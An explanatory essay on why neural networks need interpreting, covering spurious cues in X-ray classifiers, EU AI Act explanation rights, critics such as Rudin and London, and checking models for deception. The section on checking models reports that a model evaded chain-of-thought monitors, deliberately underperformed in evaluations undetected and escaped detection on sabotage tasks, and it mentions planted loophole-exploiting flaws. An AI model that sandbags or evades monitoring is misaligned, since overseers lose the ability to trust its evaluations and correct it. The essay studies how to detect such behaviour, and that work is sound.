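A deep neural network learns its representation during training, so people can't tell from its design what evidence it uses. They can't tell from its accuracy on test images either, because two networks can give the same answers using different evidence.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 X-rays from one hospital, half show a lesion, and the same half carry a scanner's tag. Network A responds only to the lesion and network B only to the tag, so both classify every X-ray correctly. Testing them on another 100,000 X-rays from the same hospital would not reveal this difference as long as the tag and lesion still occur together. At a second hospital, which doesn't use the tag, 100 of 1,000 patients have a lesion. Network A is still always right, but network B classifies every patient as healthy, so it is 90% accurate even though it misses every lesion.

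The argument also assumes that the cue will sometimes be missing or mean something else when the model is used. If every hospital always tagged its X-rays in the same way, B would do as well as A. The horse photographs with the copyright tag show that a cue can go unnoticed in training and test data for years. The stakes may also be rising. Colin and colleagues note that developers now build many systems, including ones for clinical decisions and driving, on a few pretrained image models, so a misleading feature in one model could affect many products.

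Better test data is the obvious alternative to inspecting a network. A few X-rays in which the tag and the lesion occur separately would reveal network B's reliance on the tag. But someone has to suspect the tag before collecting them, and a photograph contains many things that might accompany the label. Inspecting the network can suggest cues to test. If the cue is a tag in a corner, showing its location is enough, but a cue such as background blur is spread over the image, so it has to be named. The investigator can then confirm the suspicion by editing the image and running the network again, which requires no knowledge of the representation. This argument therefore justifies searching networks for suspicious cues, but it falls well short of showing that anyone must understand a whole network.

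### Reasons for the people affected

Another argument is that people should be able to contest a decision that harms them, and they can't do so without knowing what it was based on. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people facing an obscure algorithm can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions. The Austrian social ministry says in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses, that an explanation is often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or going to court.

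The European Union's AI Act contains two relevant duties, one of which falls on providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems. *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires them to make a system's operation transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe what the system can provide to help explain its output.

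The other duty falls on deployers. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Several conditions apply:

- The deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, a list of uses that includes biometric identification. Critical infrastructure is on the list but exempt from this right.
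- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree.
- The person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already grants the right, and no exception applies.

Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

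The Omnibus doesn't list Article 86 among the provisions it postpones, and the law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, says that dates the Omnibus doesn't specifically address stay the same. On that reading, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. It may have little effect before December 2027, however, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed until then, and a deployer could argue that no system yet meets the definition. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

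Neither article mentions saliency maps, exemplars or activations. Article 86 concerns the decision, which may involve much more than a network's output. It also covers only systems listed in Annex III, which leaves out many of the classifiers on which researchers have tested these methods. A program that looks for cancer in mammograms, for example, will usually be high-risk as a medical device, through Annex I. The research programme AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical effect because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains an equivalent one.

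People may still be owed more explanation on moral grounds than the law requires. Suppose a chain of shops bans a customer because a face-recognition system matched her to a photograph of a thief. A heat map over her eyes and mouth would point to parts of her face but give her nothing to dispute. If she were shown the photograph, which is an exemplar, she could say that it shows someone else. To find out whether a sharper picture would have cleared her, she would need a prediction. Reasons that a person can contest therefore have to reach at least the second grade, and often the third. They also have to be faithful, because a convincing but false reason would lead her to challenge the wrong thing.

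### Checking models without relying on their answers

Amodei, a developer of advanced models, worries that training could produce a model that deceives people. He writes that questioning a model is an unreliable way to detect this, and compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but can't settle the matter. He wants a check based on the model's internal activity.

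The argument depends on keeping that check separate from training. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the data that developers hold back to measure what a model has learned. If they trained a model to look harmless to the inspection method, a good result would no longer be strong evidence that the model is harmless. Even without such training, a little information about the test leaks into the model each time they use the result to adjust the training process. He therefore advises against training production models on interpretability results and against consulting these results too often. The same problem arose when researchers used saliency maps as a training reward.

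Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitoring this text is the main alternative to understanding a model's representations, but since Amodei wrote, it has become less dependable for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks.

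These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. It concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought, but doesn't name interpretability as one of them. The evidence shows that reading the chain of thought is becoming a weaker check, but doesn't establish whether reading activations would work better.

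Explanations must meet the highest standard when they are used to check a model for deception. A feature labelled "deception" is of little use unless its activation predicts deceptive behaviour in untested situations, and a developer who finds a problem will also want to correct it. Ruling deception out also requires finding most of the model's features. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3% at most, so failing to find a feature for deceit would have been weak reassurance.

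He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. Readers should allow for his interest in the research, since he also writes that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it. But his reasons for wanting an independent check would hold even if the research failed.

### Would a simpler model or a good trial do instead?

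Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can read. She argues that a simple explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because then it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. She also argues that readable models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. For example, a short list of rules about age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

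Where that holds, there is little reason to open up a black box. Images are harder because a pixel means nothing by itself, so a model has to combine pixels into features such as wheels or lesions. For images, Rudin points to ProtoPNet, a prototype network she helped develop. But training still determines which patches the network treats as similar, so the learned representation remains to be explained.

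Alex John London questions whether doctors need explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that lithium's effect on mood is still poorly understood. Medicine has also gone wrong by relying on plausible theories. He would rather have careful evidence that a system performs well at a defined task.

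This is a good reply to anyone who treats explanation as a substitute for testing. It is weaker against the example of the two networks, because B would pass a trial at the first hospital. London would restrict the system to its validated uses, which protects patients as long as someone notices when conditions change. Unlike tablets, X-rays vary between hospitals because they depend on the scanner, so the system has to be validated more often than a drug. The comparison also doesn't address the other two arguments. Lithium is meant to help the person who takes it, whereas the banned customer wants to contest what someone did to her. And a trial measures how a model behaves during the trial, which is of limited value if the model can deliberately underperform without being detected.

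### False reassurance, and usefulness as the standard

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam object to explaining single decisions to doctors and patients. If a heat map marks part of a lung, a doctor can easily assume that the network responded to what the doctor sees there, but it may have responded to something else in the same area. They recommend thorough validation instead, and see more value in explanations that help developers and auditors examine a system as a whole.

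The map showed the doctor a location, and the doctor supplied the name of what was there without noticing. Later experiments with users mostly support the objection, since people found many explanations of wrong answers convincing. The objection is much weaker against using maps to search for suspicious cues. An auditor who looks at hundreds of maps and then edits the images doesn't have to trust any single map. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the blue padding cue this way.

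In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team prefers to start from a practical problem, measure progress on tasks with checkable results, and try simple methods first. Earlier that year, it had reported that sparse-autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations.

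By this standard, a method's value has to be shown at the third or fourth grade, and a clear heat map or a coherent set of exemplars counts for nothing by itself. Amodei is closer to this view than his talk of a full "brain scan" suggests. He describes an exercise in which one group at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other groups had to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. He doesn't say how the groups with these tools compared with the rest, so we can't tell from the exercise how much the tools helped.

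How much such tasks can cover is still in dispute. A planted flaw is a fair test because its answer is known, but it covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant. Amodei wants a check-up that would also find problems in models where nobody has planted anything. A team that worked only on tasks with known answers could become very good at them and still miss other kinds of flaw. Aiming for complete understanding also carries a risk, because a team might learn a great deal about a network without detecting any flaws.
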